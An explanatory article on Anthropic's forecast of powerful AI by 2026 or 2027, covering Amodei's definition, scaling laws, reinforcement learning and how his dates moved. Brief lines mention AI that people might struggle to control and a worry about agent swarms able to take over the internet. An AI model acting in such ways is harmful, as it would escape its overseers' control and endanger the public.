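# Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by 2026 or 2027

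## What did Anthropic predict?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco that develops Claude, a family of AI models that people use for writing, programming and research. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it in 2021, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has a doctorate in biophysics and was vice president of research at OpenAI.

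In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI systems" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. As of early December 2026, that period has begun and has a few months left. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei still placed powerful AI in the future.

Anthropic worded its forecast more firmly than the essay it drew on, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). Amodei had written only that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and that it might also take much longer. Readers need the essay's definition of powerful AI to judge the forecast.

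### Models, compute, agents and AGI

This kind of AI model is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values. During training, a computer feeds the model text, compares the model's prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusts all the values slightly to improve the prediction. After trillions of words, the result is a large language model (LLM), which can continue, answer or rewrite almost any text.

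Training a model takes computing power, or compute, which researchers measure in elementary arithmetic operations. The largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to the blog Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026. Running a finished model also takes compute, though far less per answer, and a company can use the same chips for both.

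An LLM alone only produces text. An agent is an LLM that a developer has connected to tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and that works through a task in many steps, using the result of each step in the next.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, but researchers have never agreed on exactly what it covers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differing definitions. One definition common in expert surveys is AI that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures ten areas, such as reasoning and memory, using adapted versions of psychological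 tests for people. On its scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps.

Better evidence about what models can do may not settle such disputes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the example of a research team that in 2023 reported "sparks" of AGI in one of the most capable models of the day. Supporters and critics largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed on whether it counted.

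Amodei explained in a footnote that he avoided the term "AGI" because he found it imprecise and too full of science fiction and hype. He preferred "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering", and he listed the properties he meant.

### What powerful AI means

The first is intelligence. Amodei says powerful AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. By intelligence he means a general ability to solve problems, including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. His examples are proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and building difficult software from scratch. This standard is far above the well-educated adult used in *A Definition of AGI*, so a model could get full marks there and still fall short. A model might also prove theorems better than any living mathematician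 but lose marks for poor long-term memory.

Powerful AI can also use every channel open to a person who works remotely, namely text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can use them to order materials, direct an experiment, and give or take instructions. Amodei sets a stricter standard here than for intelligence, because he requires more skill than the most capable humans in the world at all of these tasks, not just most of them. On a literal reading, a model that settles famous conjectures but can't reliably use a booking website doesn't qualify.

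The predicted AI can also work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, as a smart employee would, asking for clarification where necessary. Long tasks are harder than they may look because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices its mistakes would complete a 10-step task about 90% of the time, but a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. To work for weeks, a model has to catch and fix its own mistakes.

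The predicted AI has no physical form beyond a computer screen, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. In theory, it could also design robots for its own use.

Then there is quantity. The chips that trained the model can afterwards run millions of copies of it, and Amodei added that this matched the projected size of computing clusters by about 2027. Some rough arithmetic, with round numbers that are not his, shows where such a figure comes from:

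- A training run of 10^26 operations over 100 days needs chips that perform about 10^19 operations a second.
- Suppose the model needs 10^12 operations for each word or part of a word that it writes, and writes about 30 of these a second, which is roughly a page every 20 seconds. Each copy then uses some 3 × 10^13 operations a second.
- Dividing one by the other gives between 300,000 and 400,000 copies. A cluster ten times as large could run millions.

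Amodei predicted that each copy would read and write at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He based this on the systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. Larger models run more slowly, but he judged that faster chips had so far roughly offset this. The figure covers only thinking and typing, so a copy would still have to wait for slow software to respond or for cells to grow in a dish.

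Finally, the copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with groups of them specially trained for particular jobs. Amodei summed up the list as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January 2026, he repeated the 2024 list unchanged in *The Adolescence of Technology* and asked readers to imagine a population of 50 million, each much more capable than any Nobel winner. Fortune (2026) reported his argument that a new country like that might be the most serious national security threat in a century. The list Anthropic sent to the White House was shorter and left out the copies and their speed.

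Under Amodei's definition, powerful AI could be several interacting models, and it need not be an LLM, though he thought that likely. It need not be the best at everything. He also expected people to keep an advantage in the physical world for a significant time, so AI could meet the definition without being able to do the job of a typical plumber or nurse. In this respect, the definition is easier to meet than the survey definition of AGI, which covers most professions, including those that require manual work. Amodei's definition also includes no economic test, such as a level of revenue, a number of jobs lost or a rate of growth.

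### Arrival and effects

That last omission was deliberate. Amodei treats the arrival of powerful AI as a starting point, and most of the essay is about the 5 to 10 years after it. He rejects the idea that superior intelligence would build on itself and transform the world within seconds or days, which its believers call the Singularity. He argues that even a country of geniuses would have to build hardware and wait for experiments, and that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He finds it equally implausible that more intelligence would add very little because real-world data and social factors already set the pace of progress. He can think of hundreds of scientific and social problems on which a large group of very smart people would make much faster progress.

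To find a position between the two, Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots helps little if it has run out of planes. Economists would say the marginal return to pilots, the gain from one more, has fallen close to zero. Amodei proposes similarly asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful.

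Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve. First, events in the outside world take time, and a chain of experiments in which each depends on the last may have a minimum length that no amount of thought can shorten. Second, data may be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have many ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Third, some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so each tenfold gain in the precision of the starting measurements extends the forecast by only the same fixed amount, and even an enormous increase in computing power lets a forecaster see only a little further ahead. Fourth, people impose constraints through laws, clinical trial requirements and habit, which Amodei thinks have held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. Fifth, physical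 laws limit the number of transistors on a chip and set a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information.

Amodei expects these constraints to hold powerful AI back heavily at first, but he expects it to find more and more ways around some of them over time. For example, it might learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals, or help design better trials.

His worked example is biology, the field he knows best. He estimates that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks more talent could raise that rate at least tenfold. The same few researchers make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took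 another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could be used for general gene editing. A tenfold rate would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one, because experiments need several rounds and each round takes time.

Clinical trials are the obvious obstacle to this schedule. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so regulators need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months. If each drug took about a year and many were tested in parallel, he argues, the schedule would still hold. This part of his case is weaker because it assumes that AI would produce drugs with large, obvious effects.

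Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a reply on an economics blog, accepts the question about marginal returns and much else in Amodei's essay, but argues that human imperfections, institutions and law will slow progress more than he expects. Progress could also be faster than he expects. Nothing in the definition limits intelligence to the level of a Nobel winner, and millions of tireless researchers might soon build a successor far beyond it. Amodei concedes in a footnote that powerful AI will probably help to create still more powerful AI, but he expects this to matter less than one might imagine because factors other than intelligence will limit progress. If he is wrong about these limits in either direction, his estimate of 5 to 10 years is wrong too, though neither objection affects his forecast of when powerful AI will arrive.

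Amodei expects AI to make people more productive in the short term without replacing them. If AI does 90% of a job better than people do, he expects the remaining 10% to grow until it employs almost everyone. He thinks the human economy may continue to make sense "even a little past the point" at which the country of geniuses exists, but that it will not in the long run.

Amodei expected the medical advances to come years after powerful AI, so a disease that still has no cure in 2027 is not evidence against the forecast. He wrote in October 2024 that they might be complete in 7 to 12 years on an aggressive timeline, with about two years until powerful AI and another 5 to 10 for its effects. If powerful AI arrives in late 2026 or early 2027, the advances would be complete between late 2031 and early 2037. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September 2026, Amodei (2026) still gave 5 to 10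 years for curing most major diseases, which leads to almost the same dates.

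## Why did Amodei expect it so soon?

Amodei extrapolated from ten years of watching AI models improve as developers gave them more compute and data. He expected companies to spend far more on both by 2027, and he saw no obstacle likely to stop the improvement before models overtook human experts. In November 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had "nothing but inductive inference" to show that the next two years would resemble the previous ten (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*).

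### The Big Blob of Compute

Amodei first noticed the pattern in late 2014, when he joined the Chinese technology company Baidu to work on speech recognition. Other researchers kept telling him that the field lacked the algorithms it needed. As a newcomer, he tried larger networks, more data and longer training, and the system got better. He didn't take precise measurements, and at first he thought speech might be a special case. In 2017 he saw early results from GPT-1, the first of the OpenAI models that led to ChatGPT. They convinced him that language was the best place to apply the idea, because developers could collect trillions of words of it.

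That year he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In February 2026 he described it to another podcaster, Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. The document covered robots and game-playing programs as well as language, and its central idea was that clever new techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients. Amodei recalled listing seven:

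- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality of the data, including how wide a range of material it covers
- the length of training
- an objective function, meaning the score that training tries to improve, that keeps working at any scale
- normalisation and conditioning, which he counted as the sixth and seventh, and which keep the calculations inside the network numerically stable

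He named two objective functions that scale this way, predicting the next word and reaching a goal. The second is used in reinforcement learning (RL), where a model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Speaking to Fridman, he compared network size, training time and data to the reagents in a chemical reaction, which stops when any one of them runs out.

### Scaling laws

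The 2017 hypothesis contained no numbers. A group at OpenAI supplied them three years later in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020). Amodei, who guided the project and was one of the paper's ten authors, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the group's members eventually became his co-founders at Anthropic. The group trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable values) on web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

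For each model the group recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Researchers take the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next, take the negative logarithm of that probability, and average over many tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Kaplan and colleagues found that, when they divided compute well between model size and data, the loss followed a power law:

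L = (K / C)^0.05

Here C is the training compute and K is a constant that they fitted to the results, about 3.1 × 10^8 petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day. Putting three values of C into the equation gives these results:

| Training compute | Loss | Loss compared with the first row | Typical probability given to the correct token |
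|---|---|---|---|
| 1 petaflop-day | 2.66 | 100% | 7% |
| 10 petaflop-days | 2.37 | 89% | 9% |
| 1,000 petaflop-days | 1.88 | 71% | 15% |

Ten times more compute therefore cuts the loss by only 11%, and a thousand times more cuts it by 29%. Halving the loss takes about a million times more compute. The curve impressed Amodei because it was smooth and predictable, even though the returns to compute diminish. Kaplan and colleagues saw the trend hold across eight orders of magnitude of compute.

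Later summaries often leave out these diminishing returns. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that scaling laws "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities" as compute grows. In the 2020 equation, by contrast, even a steady fall in the loss requires compute to grow exponentially. Some other measures, such as the length of task that models can complete, have grown exponentially over time, but that finding comes from a different kind of test.

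Nobody has a settled explanation for why models improve so smoothly as they grow. Amodei offered Fridman a guess that drew on his time as a physicist, and called it pure speculation. He suggested that language contains a few very common patterns, such as basic word order, and many rarer ones, such as the structure of an argument. If the patterns become rarer gradually, each larger network will pick up a few more of them, and its predictions will improve smoothly too.

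The law also cannot hold forever, because language is partly unpredictable and no model can reach a loss of zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, includes a minimum loss in its version of the equation and treats the law as only a local fit to data. Kaplan and colleagues expected their own equations to break down by about 10^4 petaflop-days, give or take a factor of ten. The largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 100 times that, and models continued to improve in the same general pattern.

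Part of the 2020 work was also wrong. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, with as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text and scored higher than Gopher on a wide range of tests. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, other researchers have reproduced the equal-growth rule, although better data reduces how much text each parameter needs.

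The correction left Amodei's main idea intact, because more compute still lowered the loss, and reaching a given loss took less compute than previously thought. But it made text scarcer, since each increase in compute now required more of it.

### From a curve to a date

The power law relates loss to compute, not time, so predicting a date also requires an estimate of how quickly usable compute will grow. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to the best American models at lower cost, Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* described three trends that were improving models at the same time.

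One reason was scaling up. Amodei gave the example that a model that cost $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. He added that another tenfold increase may be the difference between an undergraduate's skill and a PhD's.

Meanwhile, better methods and better chips were making each level of skill cheaper to reach. An idea that halves the cost of training lets a company build the 40% model for $5 million. Amodei wrote that every leading company regularly finds such savings, many of them around 1.2 times, some around 2 times and a few around 10 times. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms alone cut the cost of a given result by 1.68 times a year, and by 2025 he guessed the total rate was about 4 times a year. He argued that companies put these savings into smarter models and keep spending at least as much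 as before.

Now and then developers also find a new kind of training. Until 2023 they mainly scaled up pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. In 2024 they began to add a second stage, where the model learns through reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before it answers. This stage was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, and companies were rushing to spend hundreds of millions or billions.

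Amodei concluded that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He gave no calculation for the date, but his round figures show why he expected fast progress. He had told Fridman that the leading models of 2024 cost roughly $1 billion and that those of 2026 might cost more than $10 billion. If spending rises tenfold while costs fall fourfold in each of two years, effective compute grows 160-fold. In the coding illustration, that would raise the share of tasks a model solves from 40% to about 84%, before any gain from RL.

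He also had to judge how far models still had to go. He told Fridman that they had been at high-school level two years earlier and at undergraduate level the previous year, and were starting to reach PhD level. Anyone who would "just kind of eyeball the rate" of improvement, he said, would expect powerful AI by 2026 or 2027. His best numerical evidence came from SWE-bench, a test that asks models to fix real software problems. The top score had risen from 3% or 4% to about 50% in ten months.

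### Does reinforcement learning scale in the same way?

By February 2026 the forecast depended heavily on RL, and Patel pointed out that nobody had published a scaling law for it comparable to the one for pretraining. Amodei replied that Anthropic was seeing "the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training" across many kinds of tasks. He said other companies had reported that scores on mathematics contests rose log-linearly with training time, meaning each doubling of training time adds about the same number of points.

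Researchers had already begun to publish tests of this. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) for RL training. They fitted a curve to a run's first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the score at 100,000. RL can therefore be predictable, but their curve was S-shaped, so the gains eventually level off. A test score can't pass 100%, but a run can level off well below that.

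Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the log-linear and S-shaped curves. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters, which made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems in every step. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps, where the two were almost identical, and then continued to step 350. A model trained only on mathematics stayed close to the log-linear forecast, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. The predictions worked well for mathematics but were much less reliable for coding and planning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which looks beyond language models, argues against expecting such laws in every RL environment.

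Amodei's claim is partly right, because RL often gives smooth returns to compute, at least on the kind of task the model practises. But the published experiments are far smaller than Anthropic's training runs, so they cannot confirm or refute what he says his company sees.

### Where the argument jumps

Amodei's argument depends on falling loss leading to useful skill, a link the 2020 paper did not establish. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss meant better performance on real language tasks, though they saw how small improvements might matter a great deal. They suggested, very tentatively, that the unpredictable part of language might account for a loss of about 1.7. If so, the thousandfold increase in the table above reduces the avoidable part of the loss from 0.96 to 0.18, or by about four-fifths. The avoidable loss that remains would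 come from the hardest predictions, such as the next line of a proof, which may require following the proof.

Larger models did go on to do better on most tests, so this step has held up well so far as measured. In January 2026 Amodei described AI systems as getting "predictably better at essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure". The limit to measurable skills is important because much of what a Nobel-winning scientist does is hard to measure. Amodei told Fridman he had a strong instinct that models would at least match people in general.

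The step from a smooth curve to a date is weaker, because the forecaster must also know which point on the curve corresponds to powerful AI. The ladder from high school to PhD is a loose guide to that, since a model that answers PhD-level exam questions may still be unable to do four years of research for a thesis. On the round figures above, effective compute grows about 12 or 13 times a year. If powerful AI needs 100 times more compute than Amodei assumed, it arrives nearly two years late. If spending also stops growing, so that only the fourfold yearly savings remain, the delay is more than three years. He told Patel that he wouldn't be surprised to be wrong by a year or two.

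The last step in the argument is from coding to every other field. Code and mathematics suit RL because a computer can check the result, which is not true of most work. Amodei told Patel that he was very confident about tasks that can be verified, and that his "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty" concerned the rest. His examples were planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR and writing a novel. His definition of powerful AI requires writing extremely good novels and doing better biology than a Nobel winner, so the work he is least sure about is part of what he predicted.

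Amodei is optimistic that RL will generalize as developers add more kinds of task, because pretraining did so when its data became broader. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of stories and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to do things nobody had trained it to do, such as roughly continuing a numerical pattern in a list of house sizes and prices. Amodei says that skills are already spreading from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them.

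The experiments by Cheng and colleagues show that such spreading is not automatic. They trained two models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the Qwen model's training improved its coding but did not help everywhere else. Amodei could fairly answer that two subjects are still a narrow range of training, much like the stories GPT-1 was trained on. According to Patel, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the leading companies are betting on a far larger scale. They hope that practice on millions of checkable tasks, in thousands of settings, will produce a general ability to solve problems.

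### Running out of data

Amodei himself raised the objection in 2024 that AI companies could run short of training data. The internet holds perhaps hundreds of trillions of words, but many are repetitive or worthless, and an increasing share may come from AI. He thought companies would get around the shortage by having models generate their own training data. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go from scratch by playing against itself and became better than any human.

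Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the result always shows whether a program played well. Reinforcement learning works on mathematics and code for the same reason, and it has provided much of the new training material that Amodei hoped for. It helps less on tasks where nobody can score the attempts.

Whether pretraining still produces gains is disputed. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the growth of pretraining stalled, and that gains since late 2024 have come from RL and from letting models think for longer. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that pretraining was still delivering gains. Both could be right if Anthropic was getting more from better data and methods than from larger runs.

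Some skills never had much data. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel noted that there is no public archive of people using computers comparable in size to the archive of human writing, and he doubted that models would soon operate software reliably. But Amodei recalled that Anthropic's models had improved from about 15% to between 65% and 70% on OSWorld, a test of computer use, in about 15 months. He conceded that they were not yet reliable enough and that this was holding back their use.

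### The high cost of RL gains

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) made the most detailed case that RL would soon become too expensive. He started from two charts of scores on AIME, an American mathematics contest, that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Letting the model think for 100 times longer raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times more compute. OpenAI's chart for its next model, o3, fitted the same pattern. Ord estimated that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more RL compute.

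Scaling up RL had still been cheap, Ord argued, because it started from almost nothing. If RL makes up 1% of training costs, using ten times as much raises the total by only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. Ord thought xAI's Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025 and that the other leading companies were close behind. He expected perhaps one more cheap jump. A further millionfold increase over Grok 4 would need five data centres for every chip in the data centre that trained Grok 4, and five years of the world's electricity.

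Amodei's own figures fit this account. In January 2025 he had described companies increasing their RL spending from around $100,000 to billions of dollars, and reaching even $1 billion is a 10,000-fold increase. The rapid early gains he cited as grounds for expecting powerful AI soon came from the scale-up that Ord thought was nearly over.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, replied to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It accepts that models gain from RL largely by making good use of longer outputs, which cost money every time. But the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of its charts and there were only a few points to read. Better methods can also gain more from extra compute. In one published comparison, an improved RL recipe gained more than twice as much from each increase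 as a standard one. The cost of reaching a fixed level of skill also falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, one OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to get 27% right. By December a newer one needed about 5 million, at around a third of the cost.

Epoch AI's reply weakens Ord's numbers more than his general point. Amodei's forecast depended on the most advanced models improving quickly, and cheaper access to the capabilities of last year's models helps with that only indirectly. Still, progress did not stop after Ord's warning. In June 2026 Amodei pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he said had scrambled the world's cybersecurity. Because companies keep their RL spending secret, outsiders can't tell how much of such gains came from extra compute and how much from better methods.

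### Learning on the job

Patel's main objection is that models do not learn from experience as employees do. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, and it loses what it picks up during a conversation when the conversation ends. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending her away at the first mistake, and handing the next student written notes on what went wrong. He argued that nobody could learn to play this way, however good the notes. He had spent over 100 hours trying to get models to do simple editing work for his podcast and rated them five out of ten at it. A human editor might start no better but would improve with practice. In June 2025 he put even odds on AI learning on the job as well as a person by 2032.

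Researchers call this missing ability continual learning. The first of Amodei's two answers is that models may not need it. They start out knowing far more than any new employee, and they can learn temporarily from whatever they are given to read. He told Patel that a million tokens could amount to days or weeks of human reading. A programming agent can read a company's code in one session, while a new engineer might need six months to get to know it. Patel replied that code is unusual, because programmers write down most of what a newcomer needs to know.

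Amodei's other answer is that companies will solve the problem soon. He said in August 2025 that it was probably easier than it seemed, and Anthropic's Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In February 2026 Amodei said there was a good chance of a solution within a year or two. One approach is to let models read much more at once, which he called an engineering problem. Patel was doubtful because users report that models get worse as they have to keep track of more text.

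Other forecasters think the difference is one of degree. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on Patel's essay, suggested that people also learn by a process like RL, noticing what went well and adjusting. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and need many more examples, but they are improving on both counts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, gave even odds of a solution by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up AI research before then.

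In practice, developers have made do with having agents write down what they learn and read the notes at the start of the next session. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a 2026 post, predicted that this would become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 as models got better at deciding which notes mattered. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, also from 2026, argues more ambitiously that methods for updating the parameters themselves may be closer than most people assume. Douglas's year is almost over, and Patel still calls learning on the job the next big breakthrough.

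The gap may matter less for Amodei's definition than for the economy. Powerful AI has to work alone for hours, days or weeks. A model that can read a million tokens may be able to keep track of a project that long, but Patel's video editor, who spends six months learning what an audience likes, has to keep track of more.

### Money and power

Training compute for the leading models has grown more than fourfold a year. Patel argued in 2025 that this growth cannot continue past 2030, because chips, electricity and the share of the world economy available for training will run short. After that, progress would depend mostly on better algorithms. He therefore thought AGI would probably either arrive this decade or take much longer, with the chance falling each year after 2030.

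The limit comes after 2026 or 2027, so it doesn't count against those dates. In 2024 Amodei expected companies to be trying to build $100 billion clusters by 2027. But the limit would make it harder to recover if the forecast is wrong. If such clusters turn out to be too small, he told Fridman, developers will need still larger ones or more efficient methods, and only a few more large increases in spending are possible.

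Amodei does not risk his company on the early date either. Data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic has to order compute before it knows what it will earn. He told Patel that if he ordered as though revenue would keep growing tenfold a year, and the growth came just one year late, Anthropic would go bankrupt. He said he was cautious mainly because he was unsure how quickly customers would pay for powerful AI, and that he was more confident about when companies could build it.

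## How have the dates changed since 2023?

Dario Amodei's date for powerful AI has moved slightly later. In January 2025 he thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. In June 2026 he expected it if progress continued for another year or two, which would put it between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Over the years he also became more confident that it would arrive at all.

Comparing only the years in his forecasts can be misleading. In each forecast he also specifies a capability and a probability, and sometimes a condition, and any of these can change while the year stays the same.

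The record starts in July 2023 with *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), which Amodei submitted to a US Senate subcommittee. He gave his first interview to Patel about a week later. The two Davos entries below are remarks he made at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting, and the Paris entry is a statement he published around the time of an international AI summit there. Where he gave a number of years, the window in the last column is calculated from the month of the statement.

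| Statement | What he expected | How he put it | Calendar window |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, Senate testimony | AI that helps produce major insights across much of science and engineering | "in 2-3 years, AI systems may facilitate extraordinary insights" | July 2025 to July 2026 |
| August 2023, first Patel interview | AI that resembles a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | "could happen in two or three years" | August 2025 to August 2026 |
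| October 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace* | Powerful AI | "could come as early as 2026", or take much longer | 2026 or any later year |
| November 2024, Fridman interview | Powerful AI | By 2026 or 2027 on a straight-line extrapolation, with a mild delay most likely | 2026 to 2027, or a little later |
| January 2025, Davos | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything | Perhaps 2027, perhaps longer, but not a great deal longer | Around 2027 or somewhat later |
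| January 2025, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Most likely in 2026 or 2027 | 2026 to 2027 |
| February 2025, Paris | A "country of geniuses" | "Possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)" | 2026 to 2027, and 2030 at the latest |
| January 2026, Davos | AI at Nobel level across many fields | The 2026 or 2027 date would not turn out to be far off | Close to 2026 to 2027 |
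| January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* | Powerful AI | A "decent chance" in 1–2 years and a "very strong chance" in the next few | January 2027 to January 2028, or a few years later |
| February 2026, second Patel interview | A country of geniuses | "50/50" for one to two years, maybe one to three; 90% within ten | February 2027 to February 2028 or 2029; 90% by February 2036 |
| June 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Powerful AI | "likely" if scaling laws hold for "only a year or two longer" | June 2027 to June 2028 |
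| September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* | A swarm of AI agents able to take over the internet | A worry that this could be possible in 6–12 months | March to September 2027 |
| November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | AI "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain" | A description of the present | None |

### How far the date slipped

The simplest way to compare the forecasts is by the latest date in each. In January 2025, the latest year Amodei thought most likely was 2027, and in June 2026 his range ran to the middle of 2028. The end of his range moved about six months later over those seventeen months.

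The middle of the window moved further, from the start of 2027 to December 2027. Some of that shift is automatic, because a window that opens in 2026 loses its early months as they pass without powerful AI. Suppose a forecaster in January 2025 thought every month of 2026 and 2027 equally likely, and then only ruled out months as they passed. By mid-June 2026, the midpoint of the remaining window would be late March 2027, about three months later than the original midpoint. Amodei's midpoint was more than eight months later than that, so he had either changed his mind or started speaking more loosely.

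His date moved later, but by less than the time that passed. The middle of the window was 23 months away in January 2025 and 18 months away in June 2026. If the date hadn't moved, it would have been between six and seven months away by then.

This analysis relies heavily on casual phrases. "A year or two" may mean "by the middle of 2028". The window would then already have been open in June 2026, and its midpoint would be June 2027, within three months of the midpoint given by crossing off the months that have passed. The evidence supports a slip of between half a year and a year, but nothing more precise.

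The clearest sign of a slip is in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where Amodei restated his 2024 estimate as a wait of perhaps only "1–2 years". The original essay, published in October 2024, named 2026, which was then roughly one to two years away. In January 2026 the same phrase pointed to 2027 or the start of 2028, so he had given a later date, apparently without noticing. Later in the same essay he asked readers to suppose that the country of geniuses appeared in about 2027, so the date he had in mind had probably slipped only a little.

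He has never presented the change in dates as a miss. At Davos that month, when a moderator reminded him of the 2026 or 2027 forecast, he said exact dates were hard to know but he did not expect to be far off. In February he told Patel that he wouldn't be surprised to be wrong by a year or two. That would extend 2027 to 2028 or 2029, so the window he gave in June 2026 is within that margin.

### What he expected in 2023

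The 2023 forecasts were about less capable AI, so the difference of about a year between the 2023 and 2024 dates in the last column is probably not another slip.

In the Senate testimony, Amodei sorted the risks of AI by how soon he expected them. He expected that in two to three years AI would be so much better at science and engineering that people could misuse it for large-scale destruction. He put highly autonomous AI, which people might struggle to control, in the long term and gave no date. Powerful AI as he later defined it needs both scientific skill and autonomy, so he had given a date only for the scientific skill.

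Amodei based the two to three years on growth in three inputs. Developers were using two to five times more chips each year, chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and training methods were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Together, these multiply effective compute by 6 to 20 times a year. A developer would have about 32 times more after two years at the slow rate, and 8,000 times more after three years at the fast rate. That range is too wide to predict when any particular skill will arrive, and Amodei called his forecast only a "straightforward extrapolation".

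The testimony was most specific about biology. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying the steps in making a biological weapon that can't be found on Google or in textbooks. It found that 2023 models could fill in some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei told the senators there was a "substantial risk" that models could fill in all of them in two to three years if companies did not add safeguards. When Patel asked him about this soon afterwards, he said the chance was not 100% and "could be 50-50".

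In June 2026, with about a month of the three years left, Amodei wrote that serious cyber risks had arrived and that biological risks "may soon follow". By his own account, the biological danger was behind the earlier forecast. This is only a loose test, because the forecast was about models without safeguards and Anthropic had been adding safeguards since 2023. Progress in science more generally was also behind the forecast. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that models were "beginning to make progress" on unsolved mathematical problems, which was well short of extraordinary insights across many disciplines.

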